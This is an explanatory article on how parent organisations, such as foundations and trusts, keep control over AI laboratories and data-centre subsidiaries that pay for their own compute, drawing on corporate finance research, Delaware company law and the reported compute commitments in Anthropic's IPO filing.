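# How AI developers' parent organisations oversee affiliates and subsidiaries that pay for their own compute and deployments

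## Parents, affiliates and control: the terms

Many organisations that develop or sell artificial intelligence (AI) models, or rent out the computers these models need, have a parent. A parent is an organisation that can decide who runs another organisation, usually through shares or a right to appoint directors. It may be a listed technology group, a charitable foundation, a trust or a state fund.

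A parent often controls a subsidiary through funding as well as votes. AI development needs large amounts of compute (the chips, data centres and power that train and run models), so a young laboratory with no income has to ask its owner to fund every large purchase. Some laboratories and data-centre companies now earn revenue, borrow in their own name or bring in outside investors, and can carry out their plans without new money from the parent. A subsidiary, affiliate or division that can do this is a self-funding unit. The question is which of the parent's means of control still work once the unit no longer needs its money.

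### Companies, divisions and affiliates

A subsidiary is a company that a parent controls. *§ 230.405 Definitions of terms* (2011), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or other means. A subsidiary is majority-owned if its parent holds more than half the votes for directors, and wholly owned if the parent holds substantially all the voting shares. Affiliate is a broader term that covers a company that controls another, a company that another controls, and companies that share a controller. Two subsidiaries of the same parent are therefore affiliates even if neither controls the other.

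A division is part of a company and has no separate legal existence. It has no shares or board, and the contracts it negotiates bind the company. In practice, a division can differ little from a wholly owned subsidiary. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Regal Tube, a Chicago maker of steel tubing. One owner had run it as a division, and the next, Copperweld, had moved it into a wholly owned subsidiary. The Court saw no meaningful difference between the two arrangements. It held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, because they have "a complete unity of interest". The Court declined to rule on companies that a parent owns jointly with outside shareholders.

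A joint venture is a company that two or more partners own, dividing its control by contract. A special purpose company is a separate company that exists to own and finance one project, such as a data centre. A small group with invented names can hold all of these:

- Parent owns 100% of Lab, and Lab owns 75% of Sales.
- Research is a division inside Lab.
- Parent owns 50% of Venture, and Partner, an unrelated company, owns the other 50%.
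- Venture owns 100% of Site, a special purpose company with one data centre.

Parent controls Lab directly and Sales indirectly, and its control over Sales is complete even though other people own a quarter of the shares. Venture is harder to classify. In a similar case in its merger-notification rules (in a text last amended in 1987), the FTC, the US competition agency, treated both half-owners as parents of the company between them. Under those rules, either a 50% holding or a contractual power to name half the directors is enough for control. Control therefore doesn't require shares, which matters where the parent is a foundation. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, a charitable foundation and a university each name three of the six directors of a non-profit hospital, and each controls it.

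Other laws define control differently, so a data-centre company can be an affiliate for one purpose but not for another. The FTC's 1987 text excludes a company with a 30% holding and no other rights from the controlling group. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control*, which US officials use to decide whether a foreign investor controls an American business, gives an example in which a 9% holder has control because it can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives. Accountants use a separate test to decide whether a parent must consolidate another company, which means reporting that company's assets and debts as its own. SEC accounting rules in the Code of Federal Regulations can require consolidation without a majority holding if a parent-subsidiary relationship exists by some other means.

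### Five means of control

A parent's most general means of control is appointing and removing directors, since directors take or delegate most other decisions. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, the board manages the company unless the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise, under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*. A parent with most of the votes normally leaves signing leases and launching products to the directors it picks or the people they hire. Holders of a majority of the votes can generally remove any director, with or without a reason. The main exception is a board whose members serve staggered terms, where shareholders need cause unless the charter waives that protection. Under a 2010 court decision described in Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, directors cannot remove one another, so a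 unit's board cannot expel a director whom the parent appointed.

Funding gives a parent influence over a unit even without a vote. The funding share is the fraction of a unit's spending that the parent supplies and could therefore withhold. If a laboratory plans to spend $10 billion in a year and $8 billion comes from its parent, the parent can end most of the plan by refusing. If the parent supplies only $500 million, the laboratory can still go ahead with 95% of the plan. Parents also supervise spending that they do not finance. In *Bestfoods*, a 1998 pollution case, the US Supreme Court treated supervision of a subsidiary's finances and capital budget as ordinary conduct for an investor, which should not by itself make the parent directly liable, according to the law firm Reed Smith (1998). Parents therefore have wide legal freedom to review a unit's budget, but the review may have little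 force if the money is already in the unit's account.

A reserved power is a decision that a company may not take without the approval of its parent or of a named shareholder. Statute creates some of these powers. Under the Delaware Code, for example, directors who want to change the charter must put the amendment to a meeting of stockholders. Charters and shareholder agreements create the rest, which vary from firm to firm. The foreign-investment rule in the Code of Federal Regulations has a useful list of decisions to reserve, which covers the sale of principal assets, major expenditure, new debt or shares, the operating budget, new lines of business, significant contracts and the appointment of senior managers. The rule also distinguishes control from the standard protections for small investors. An investor with 13% of the shares, one of seven board seats and only those protections, such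 as a veto over bankruptcy or over a sale of all the assets, does not have control. In another example, a general partner with 2% of a partnership controls it alone until the two large passive partners obtain a veto over major investments and the right to choose certain board representatives, after which all three have control. An investor with only a veto can block a contract but cannot make the company sign a different one.

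These powers are much less useful if the parent does not know what its unit is doing. Access to information covers accounts and forecasts and, in AI, contracts with chip suppliers and the results of tests on unreleased models. The parent usually gets this information through the directors it appoints, but they see largely what managers show them. The Delaware Code protects directors from liability when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, so a parent's appointees can do their job properly and still learn about a problem late.

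The last means of control is owning something the unit cannot work without. A parent may own the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the chips, or the brand under which the product sells, and license them to the unit on terms it can enforce or decline to renew. This control does not depend on owning shares. Mondaq's *Affiliate Status Under SEC and Nasdaq Rules* lists commercial leverage, alongside votes and vetoes, among the factors that support a finding of control. Suppliers can also have this leverage. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns investors about its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and distribute its models while building rival ones. Anthropic says its business could suffer if these companies curtail, reprice or end that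 supply.

### Share classes and public benefit corporations

Shareholders' voting power need not be proportional to their investment. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, a company may issue several classes of shares with full, limited or no voting rights, and may make those rights depend on outside events. A charter can give one class the right to elect its own directors and give those directors more than one vote each at board meetings. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A founder or foundation with a small part of a company's value can therefore keep a majority on its board through repeated fundraising rounds. In the commentator Zvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has a special founders' share alongside a trust, while OpenAI has a foundation above a company that raises its own money.

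A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Delaware introduced the form on 1 August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*). The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the purpose in the charter. A director meets this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. The company must report on its purpose to its stockholders at least every two years, but need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, can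 sue over how the board strikes the balance. The form therefore gives directors room to put safety ahead of profit but does little to compel them. A parent that wants a stronger guarantee needs one of the five means above.

### Three ways for a unit to pay for itself

Retained earnings are profits that a company keeps and reinvests instead of paying them to its owners. In Delaware, the company's own board makes that decision. Under the Delaware Code, directors "may" declare dividends, subject to the charter, and may set money aside as a reserve for any proper purpose. A subsidiary therefore keeps its profit until its directors pay it out, and a parent that wants the cash has to go through the directors it appoints. The parent doesn't need this step for a division, whose revenue it already owns.

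A unit can also pay its own bills before it has any profit to retain. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and had a compute bill of $8.9 billion, including $2.4 billion for serving customers. Zvi puts its cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion and calls the company profitable. The accounts show a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), and a loss of about $8.4 billion remains after excluding a $72.4 billion change in fair value. Cash matters more for control than whether a unit is called profitable or loss-making, because a unit that can meet its bills does not have to ask its parent for money.

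A unit whose customers have promised to pay for years ahead can pledge those payments to a lender in return for money to build. If the parent doesn't guarantee the loan, it depends on the customers' credit, and the parent has no guarantee to withhold. Under SEC rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a "totally held" subsidiary owes no material debt outside its group apart from ordinary short-term bills. A large outside loan takes a subsidiary out of that category and gives the lender an interest in how it behaves. Lenders commonly ask for limits on dividends, asset sales and further debt, which give them powers like those a parent reserves for itself.

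Partners' capital is money from outside investors, who may also be suppliers or customers. Reuters reported that the chip maker AMD has committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply compute that Anthropic expects to exceed $20 billion in value. This source of funding is the most likely to reduce a parent's share of the votes, since partners who invest large sums may want board seats and vetoes. The size of a partner's stake is a poor guide to how much control it gets. In one example in the Code of Federal Regulations, an investor with 7% of the votes has control because it can also terminate the company's significant contracts.

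### Compute commitments and deployment

Two kinds of decision matter most when a parent tries to oversee an AI unit. One is signing a compute commitment, a contract to buy or lease years of compute that is usually costly to cancel. Anthropic's confidential prospectus, which Reuters saw in September 2026, put its expected spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. The contracts with Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and the equipment leases connected with Broadcom ($161.2 billion) account for roughly that share. If Anthropic uses less of Google's capacity than it promised, it pays the difference. The exception is an agreement with xAI worth up to $84.5 billion, which is largely cancelable at 90 days' notice.

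Published totals for these contracts differ. After the public filing of October 2026, MarketWatch put the total at up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK points out that this figure mixes fixed commitments with potential spending and that the total is redacted in the filing. The filing does disclose that the commitments run as far as 2045. Whatever the total, a parent that objects after signature can replace the whole board, but the affiliate will still owe the same money. The parent has to exert its influence before the contract is signed, through a reserved power over large commitments or through directors who will vote against them.

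The other decision is deployment, which means making a model available for use, inside the company or to customers. How far a company can reverse this depends on how it releases the model. It can switch off a model whose weights it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model, and customers may have built products on it. Once the company publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies. So here too, a right to approve the release beforehand is more useful to a parent than a right to dismiss the managers afterwards.

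Decisions about compute and deployment also affect each other. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity arrives, compared with annualised revenue of about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026. A laboratory with bills that large needs new models on sale to pay them, so compute commitments signed this year add to the pressure to deploy in later years.

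## How a unit's own earnings weaken its parent's budget control

A laboratory that earns enough to pay for its own compute no longer has to justify each large purchase to its parent in advance, unless some other rule requires it. Economists have studied the same change in ordinary companies since the 1980s, between shareholders and managers and between head offices and their divisions. Much of their evidence comes from oil companies and conglomerates, which differ from AI laboratories in ways that affect some of the conclusions.

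### Free cash flow

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) argues that managers, who act for shareholders, often gain by making the company larger than shareholders would want. Growth gives managers control of more resources, their pay tends to rise with sales, and new posts let them promote their staff. When a company needs new capital, it must open its plans to investors, who may refuse or ask a high price. It avoids this scrutiny and the risk of refusal if it can finance projects from its own cash.

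Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital, roughly the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. A company that takes in $10 billion and has $6 billion of such projects has $4 billion of free cash flow. Shareholders would be better off receiving the $4 billion, but Jensen expected managers to prefer spending it on weaker projects or letting costs rise.

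Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and consumption then fell, leaving the companies with both excess capacity and high profits. In 1984 the ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring even though average returns were below the cost of capital. In estimates Jensen cites, each dollar spent on exploration and development produced future cash flows worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. The companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker. Jensen ranks these purchases among the least successful of the decade, though he attributes part of the failure to bad luck.

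The theory fits an AI laboratory only in part. A laboratory whose worthwhile projects cost more than it earns has no free cash flow in Jensen's sense, however much cash it takes in. He made an exception for such companies because they must return regularly to the financial markets, where investors can judge the managers and their plans. But the exception holds only if the projects are worthwhile. If managers overrate the return on a data centre, the laboratory may have free cash flow without anyone knowing it. Jensen's point about scrutiny applies to good and bad projects alike, because managers who can pay for them from earnings avoid outside review.

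### Headquarters and its divisions

Inside a group, headquarters takes the place of the capital market. It can take cash from one division and give it to another, a practice that Stein (1997) called winner-picking in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*. Stein compared headquarters with a bank, which can refuse a loan but has no right to move cash between its borrowers. Winner-picking can create value even if headquarters cannot raise any extra money for the group as a whole.

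*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) summarises the 1997 paper's explanation of why headquarters should allocate money well even if its own executives also like to build empires. For a given size of empire, a chief executive will still want a valuable one, and so has a reason to move money to where it earns most.

A subsidiary's directors must agree to pay out or lend its cash before the parent can use it. A group can therefore put money into a promising AI subsidiary more easily than it can move the subsidiary's later profits elsewhere.

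Scharfstein and Stein then asked what happens when division managers bargain for money. Their model has two divisions and two periods. In the first period, each manager divides his time between productive work and improving his prospects with other employers, for example by speaking at conferences. In the second, the chief executive allocates new capital and tries to keep both managers, because output falls if either leaves. A manager stays if

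w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r)

Here w is extra cash pay and I is the division's investment budget. The term θk(I) is the output from that budget, where θ is the division's productivity, and γ is the fraction of the output that the manager enjoys as a private benefit, such as status. On the right, g(r) is what the manager could get elsewhere after spending r of his time on his prospects. The chief executive can keep him with more cash or a bigger budget. Outside investors would prefer extra cash pay, but they take no part in the negotiation, and a chief executive who has other uses for the cash would rather give the manager a bigger budget.

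Managers of weak divisions have less productive work to give up, so they spend more time improving their prospects, and capital moves from strong divisions to weak ones. At most, the last dollar invested in the strong division earns 1 + γ/φ times as much as the last dollar invested in the weak one, where φ is the fraction of output that the chief executive enjoys. If γ and φ are equal, this limit is twice as much. If the chief executive acts purely for investors, φ is 1 and the gap almost disappears, because γ is small.

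*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) reached a similar result with a different model, in which a division can cooperate with the rest of the company or help itself at the others' expense, for instance by running down a shared brand. Headquarters has limited power to prevent this, so it buys cooperation by moving funds towards the weaker division. Money still goes to the better opportunities when divisions are similar, but it can go to the least efficient division when they differ widely. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the three economists tested an earlier version of the model on 108,050 observations from 1979 to 1993, each covering one business line of one company in one year. Diversified companies traded at an average discount of 9.6% relative to single-business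 companies, although a number traded at a premium.

Economists dispute how much of this is cause and effect. Scharfstein and Stein report the objection that divisions of conglomerates may differ from independent companies in ways the data do not record. They also cite a reply that compared the same divisions before and after they left their conglomerates, and found that the divisions' investment tracked opportunities less closely before they left.

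In these models, a highly profitable AI unit would be the strong division that subsidises the others, so its managers would have good reason to want a separate company that keeps its own cash. They might also bargain harder than the models predict. Scharfstein and Stein's result about weak divisions holds only if managers' outside offers do not rise too steeply with the industry's productivity, and that assumption is doubtful for people who run AI laboratories.

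### Evidence from falling and rising cash

In *Cash Flow and Investment*, Lamont (1997) used the 1986 collapse in oil prices to test whether one part of a company depends on cash from another. He studied oil companies' subsidiaries in other industries. Cheaper oil should not have made these businesses worse investments, so any cut in their investment was probably due to the loss of oil money. The Federal Reserve economist Schnure (1997) reports in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* that the sample had 26 companies and 39 non-oil units. The units' investment fell by an average of 1.46% of sales, with a median of 0.95%, and the companies cut non-oil investment significantly compared with the industry median. The cuts came mainly in units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. On Lamont's reading, a cash shortage at the parent hurts subsidised units much more than those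 that fund themselves.

Schnure doubts that the companies were short of cash. Cash flow rose at six of them, and seven others cut capital spending by far more than their cash flow had fallen. Together the 26 companies held $31.5 billion in cash and securities in 1986, over 25% more than a year earlier, and more than half of them bought back shares. He found only two, Fina and Zapata, that were clearly short of cash, and thought both had probably been short in 1985 too. Fina's chemical business cut investment by 0.95% of sales, exactly the median, even though its parent was short of cash. If Schnure is right, most of the companies saw fewer good projects, and Lamont's figures do not measure what a unit loses when its parent runs out of money.

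Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) studied sudden increases in cash in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* They searched newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986 and found 110 companies that had won or lost awards in lawsuits. Excluding companies whose business prospects might have changed because of the award left 34. Removing small awards, companies with missing filings and companies that had lost left 11. The median award, after taxes and legal fees, was $8.9 million, and the median ratio of award to assets was 22%. The largest award, which Pennzoil won from Texaco, was $2.31 billion.

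These companies had few good uses for the money. Their median Tobin's Q, measured in the study as market value divided by the book value of assets, was 0.52, so investors valued the typical company at about half its book value. Managers serving shareholders should mostly have paid the awards out. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the managers' behaviour best fitted the aim of keeping the company alive and independent with themselves in charge. The rival theory, that managers are loyal to shareholders but lack outside finance, fitted the evidence only when stretched considerably.

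Eleven mostly weak companies are a poor guide to a fast-growing laboratory, but the finding about motive may apply more widely, since managers who value independence have a reason to hold on to cash even when they have no plan for it. A later study, *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow* (Harford and Haushalter, 1998, preliminary draft), had less clear results. It examined oil producers that received a brief windfall at the start of the Persian Gulf Crisis, most of which expanded. Managers' self-interest and the cost of outside finance both helped to explain how the producers used the money, and neither explanation dominated. Producers whose managers owned more of the company put less of the windfall into expansion.

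### The funding share

A simple formula shows how a parent's influence over a budget shrinks as the unit earns more. Suppose the unit's budget has three sources: P from the parent, E from retained earnings, and k dollars of outside money for each dollar of E, because lenders and investors offer more to a unit that earns more. The funding share is

f = P / (P + E(1 + k))

E is best measured in cash, because a unit can report a loss, as Anthropic did, and still pay its bills. The table uses invented figures and holds the parent's contribution at $2 billion and k at 0.5.

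| Retained earnings (E) | Outside money (kE) | Total budget | Parent's share (f) | Outsiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | 25% | 25% |
| $8 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion | 14% | 29% |
| $16 billion | $8 billion | $26 billion | 8% | 31% |

The parent pays as much as before, but its share of the unit's budget falls from 25% to 14% to 8%. To keep its share at 25% when the unit retains $16 billion, the parent would have to contribute $8 billion.

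Even these percentages can overstate the parent's influence over a particular project. If the parent refuses to pay for a data centre, the unit can use its own money and cut something else. A refusal is certain to stop the project only if the project costs more than E(1 + k), the most the unit can spend without its parent. That limit is $6 billion when the unit retains $4 billion and $12 billion when it retains $8 billion. A $10 billion data centre therefore needs the parent's money in the first case but not in the second. Releasing a finished model usually takes much less new money than building a data centre, so a parent is likely to lose its financial veto over deployment first.

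The formula also treats k as fixed. Lenders may see the parent's contribution as a sign that it will rescue the unit if necessary, and may withdraw if the parent does. A unit with $16 billion of retained earnings would lose $6 billion, or 23% of its budget, if half the outside money left along with the parent's. If lenders trust the unit itself, they may instead replace the parent's contribution, leaving the unit's budget unchanged.

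### Who decides on dividends

The illustration holds only if the parent cannot take the earnings out of the unit or chooses not to. Suppose the unit earns $16 billion and pays $12 billion of it as a dividend to a parent that owns all the shares. The unit keeps the other $4 billion and raises $2 billion outside. If the parent still contributes $2 billion, its funding share returns to 25%. If it also returns the whole dividend to the unit for projects it approves, it supplies $14 billion of a $20 billion budget, or 70%. The unit is just as profitable as it was when the parent's share was 8%, so control of the budget depends on who decides on dividends.

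The directors of a Delaware subsidiary decide whether it pays a dividend, and company law limits what shareholders can order. A parent that appoints most of the directors can still usually expect a dividend if the subsidiary has the money, but a foundation that appoints only a minority cannot count on one. Outside shareholders make dividends a more expensive means of control. A parent with 75% of the shares would receive $9 billion of a $12 billion dividend, and the other $3 billion would leave the group. Lenders may also have restricted dividends. Governments, too, have to settle dividends with the profitable companies they own.

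A parent may also have good financial reasons to leave the money with the unit. In the example, the dividend reduces the unit's budget from $26 billion to $20 billion even if the parent returns all of it, because outsiders provide money in proportion to the earnings that the unit keeps. A parent that funds the group's best projects first will also want the unit to have the cash if those projects are the unit's. The parent is therefore most likely to give up control of the budget when the unit is doing well and can afford its largest plans.

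An agreed dividend policy gives the parent limited protection. Jensen considered promises of future dividends weak because managers can cut them later. He thought debt was more binding because creditors can take a company to bankruptcy court if it misses payments. A parent could exchange some of its shares in the unit for debt, so that the unit owes it interest whether or not the unit's directors want to pay. To enforce the debt, however, the parent might have to bankrupt its own subsidiary, and managers who know this may not take the threat seriously.

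### Lenders, directors and parents that overspend

A unit that no longer needs its parent still has lenders and customers, who may restrain its spending. Jensen argued that debt disciplines managers and cited share prices as evidence. When companies swapped shares for debt or made similar changes that increased their borrowing, average two-day share price gains ranged from 2.2% to 21.9%. But his argument applies to companies that borrow and pay the proceeds out to shareholders. If a company keeps the proceeds, its managers have more cash to spend, and Jensen notes that share prices tended to fall when companies sold new debt. An AI unit that borrows to build data centres keeps the proceeds, so it can carry out a larger plan now, though it will owe interest later.

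Customers restrain a unit's spending by buying from a cheaper or better rival. Jensen expected this pressure to be weaker in new activities and in those that earn unusually high returns, and AI development is new. Lenders want repayment and customers want a working product, so neither group has much reason to oppose a profitable release that the parent considers unsafe.

Jensen also relied on takeovers to stop managers wasting money. In three oil mergers of the period, including Chevron's with Gulf, shareholders gained over $17 billion in total, and the merging companies cut excess spending on exploration. No outsider can mount a hostile takeover of a unit whose parent holds most of the votes, so the parent has to act itself if the unit's managers waste money.

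A parent with full power over a unit's board can block a plan it does not fund by replacing the directors. This is the best reason not to treat the parent's share of funding as a general measure of control. Using that power has a drawback, though. In one version of Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers protect themselves by keeping opaque accounts and hiding information, so that a successor would struggle to run the division. A parent that no longer receives funding requests also loses a regular source of information about the unit's plans, so it may learn too late that it has a reason to replace anyone.

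A parent that pays for everything can still spend badly, so taking cash away from a unit saves nothing if headquarters spends it on something worse. The oil companies that wasted money on exploration had full control over their subsidiaries' budgets. Scharfstein and Stein cite evidence that conglomerates invest more in line with their opportunities when top managers own more of the shares, which suggests that how well a parent controls spending depends on its own incentives. A foundation or trust that puts safety first may want control of the budget for a different reason, because it may need to stop a project that would make money.

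## What company law lets a parent order

A parent that cannot veto a subsidiary's funding has to rely on its powers as an owner. Those powers are limited because the subsidiary is a separate legal person, which owns its chips and models, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. The parent owns shares, which carry votes and a claim to dividends, but it cannot sign or cancel a lease in the subsidiary's name.

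Because the board manages a Delaware subsidiary, an instruction from the parent is legally a request, though the parent can usually replace directors who refuse. English law allows more direct orders, since the model articles that many private companies in England use let holders of 75% of the votes direct the board to take or refrain from a particular action.

Courts can respect the separation between a parent and its subsidiary even when the parent is the sole owner. The treatise *Delaware Corporation Law and Practice* cites Pauley Petroleum v. Continental Oil, in which the court refused to order a Delaware parent to make its wholly owned Mexican subsidiary drop a lawsuit.

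### Subsidiaries with a single owner

A parent comes closest to having a right to give orders when it owns all of a subsidiary's shares. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp* (1988) that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders".

In August 1986 Panhandle, a gas pipeline group, decided to distribute all the stock of Anadarko, its exploration company, to its own shareholders on 1 October. Investors began trading the new shares in early September, before Panhandle had distributed them. On 30 September Anadarko's board approved, by three votes to two, contracts that favoured Panhandle. According to Anadarko, the contracts cut the price of its gas and settled Panhandle's past debts to it for less than ten cents on the dollar. The three directors who voted in favour then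 resigned, and a new board cancelled the contracts and sued.

Anadarko lost because Panhandle was its only owner until the handover, so neither Panhandle nor the directors owed any duty to the people who were about to become shareholders. Panhandle had also warned investors in writing that the contracts would probably get worse for Anadarko.

Directors of a wholly owned laboratory can therefore withdraw a profitable model because the parent wants them to, and there is no other shareholder to complain. The case also shows the value of acting early, since a parent that plans to sell part of a laboratory can set its vetoes, model licences and compute contracts while it is still the sole owner, and tell buyers about them.

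The rule is limited when a subsidiary becomes insolvent, because its creditors can then sue the directors on its behalf, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in Gheewalla (2007). A subsidiary that pays for its own compute may have large creditors. Courts have also differed on the rule itself. In First American v. Al-Nahyan (1998), a federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary owe duties to the subsidiary itself.

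### Subsidiaries with outside shareholders

When a subsidiary has other shareholders, its controlling parent owes it a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty to someone whose interests are in the parent's hands. How strictly a court enforces this duty depends on whether the parent is dealing with itself. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien* (1971). Sinclair owned about 97% of Sinven, a Venezuelan oil company, and nominated its whole board. A holder of about 3,000 of the 120,000 public shares complained about dividends, lost opportunities to expand, and a broken contract.

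The court held that the fairness test, which requires the parent to prove that a transaction was objectively fair, applies only to self-dealing. Self-dealing occurs when a parent uses its control to take something from the subsidiary to the exclusion of the minority shareholders and at their expense. In other cases the business judgment rule applies, and judges leave a board's decision alone if it has any rational business purpose.

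Sinclair's subsidiary Sinven paid $108 million in dividends between 1960 and 1966, $38 million more than it earned, when Sinclair needed cash. The court still applied the business judgment rule, because minority shareholders received their proportionate share and the dividends complied with the statute. A parent that controls the board can therefore use such dividends to take cash out of a self-funding subsidiary, even if this leaves the subsidiary unable to expand. A dividend paid only on the parent's class of shares would probably have been self-dealing.

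The plaintiff also lost the claim about expansion. Sinclair had developed oil fields in Alaska, Canada and Paraguay through other subsidiaries, but nobody could identify an opportunity that had come to Sinven and that Sinclair had taken. By the same reasoning, a group with scarce chips could probably send them to one laboratory rather than another, unless the group took a supply deal that the second laboratory had found for itself. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* also lets a company give up its claim to specified kinds of opportunity in advance, so a parent can reserve certain deals for itself before outsiders invest in a subsidiary.

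The plaintiff won the claim over Sinven's contract to sell its oil to another Sinclair company, which paid late and bought less than the promised minimum. This was self-dealing, since Sinclair received the oil and the minority shareholders did not, and Sinclair failed to prove that leaving the contract unenforced was fair. A parent that promises to buy computing or model access from a partly owned affiliate has to keep its promise or justify breaking it.

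*Sinclair* left controlling shareholders more freedom than later law did. *Delaware Supreme Court's 1971 Opinion in Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (2008) quotes law professor Bob Thompson, who thought the case made room for "selfish" ownership but other doctrines had since constrained majority holders. By the 2020s, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025), courts would generally apply the fairness test to any deal with a controlling shareholder that gave it a benefit not shared proportionally with other shareholders.

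Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) shifted the law back in favour of controlling stockholders by rewriting the rules on their transactions. Taft's *Delaware Revamps Corporate Law With Senate Bill 21* explains that approval by a committee or by a vote of the disinterested stockholders is now enough to protect most such deals. A deal that takes the company private needs approval from both disinterested directors and disinterested stockholders to be protected. Without the required approval, the deal must be fair. The protection covers only controllers that meet the act's definition, which generally requires at least one-third of the votes if the controller has neither a majority nor the right to choose most directors. *What Newly Amended DGCL §144 Says (and Does Not Say)* (2025) gives the example of a founder who controls a company in practice with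 28% of the shares and so falls below that threshold.

Directors of a partly owned subsidiary also have to make their own judgments. In McMullin v. Beran (2000), a complaint alleged that the directors of ARCO Chemical had left the sale of the company to ARCO, which owned 80% of it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. ARCO could vote its shares as it liked, but the directors still had to reach their own informed view on whether the price was good for all shareholders.

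### Reserved powers in charters and contracts

A parent can avoid arguing over each decision by reserving certain powers in advance. The largest recent dispute in Delaware over such powers concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. In 2014 the bank agreed not to take eighteen kinds of action without approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, acting through companies he controlled. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (2026), a later case about a similar agreement, reproduces the list. It covers debt, investments and new lines of business above $20 million, as well as the annual budget, dividends, material contracts, senior appointments and the bank's name.

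An AI parent with this list could block most compute commitments, since a large lease would be a material contract. It would have much less power over deployment, because a new model that replaces an old one is not a new line of business and may need no new contract. To veto product releases, the parent would have to add them to the list. It would also have to specify which companies the list covers. Some of the Moelis vetoes extended to "Controlled Affiliates", a term the contract should define because statutes define "affiliate" differently.

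In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, held most of the provisions invalid. The Delaware Code allows limits on a board's power to manage if they are in the charter or the statute, but these were in a contract. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster wrote that with so many approvals required, "the Board is not really a board". Goodwin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Governance Rights in Stockholder Agreement* (2024) noted that most or all of the provisions would have been valid in the charter.

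Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding Section 122(18), which took effect on 1 August 2024, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*. The section lets a company make contracts of this kind with current or future stockholders. Under the Delaware Code, the company may promise not to take certain actions, to get someone's consent before taking them, or to make sure that it or its directors do a particular thing. A promise is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter or if Delaware law would forbid it even in a charter.

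The new section did not apply to cases already in court, so the Moelis appeal went ahead under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision because the challenge came too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). Delay can defeat a challenge to a voidable act, which stands until a court annuls it, but not to a void act, which never has any effect. The court held that the provisions were voidable at worst because the bank could lawfully have put them in its charter. It did not decide whether they were valid in a contract under the old law. A parent writing a new agreement should therefore rely on section 122(18) rather than on the appeal.

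In *Goosehead*, Laster also read the Supreme Court's reasoning to imply that a charter can require a stockholder's approval for very detailed matters, that such clauses can limit even the board's core powers, and that they can alter the directors' duties. These are a trial judge's inferences from an opinion that did not discuss every point, and a later court could narrow them.

*Goosehead* is even more relevant to a self-funding unit. The founders of this insurance company and other early owners kept their vetoes for as long as they held 10% of the shares, along with the right to nominate most of the board. They later sold enough stock to lose their majority but kept both rights. In 2022 the company appointed the founders' 30-year-old son as its finance chief, and the share price fell by more than 21% in a day. A settlement narrowed the vetoes and let the board act without the owners' approval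 where its legal duties require it. A parent whose stake shrinks as its laboratory raises outside money could use a similar threshold to keep its rights, but those rights would also let it keep poor managers in place.

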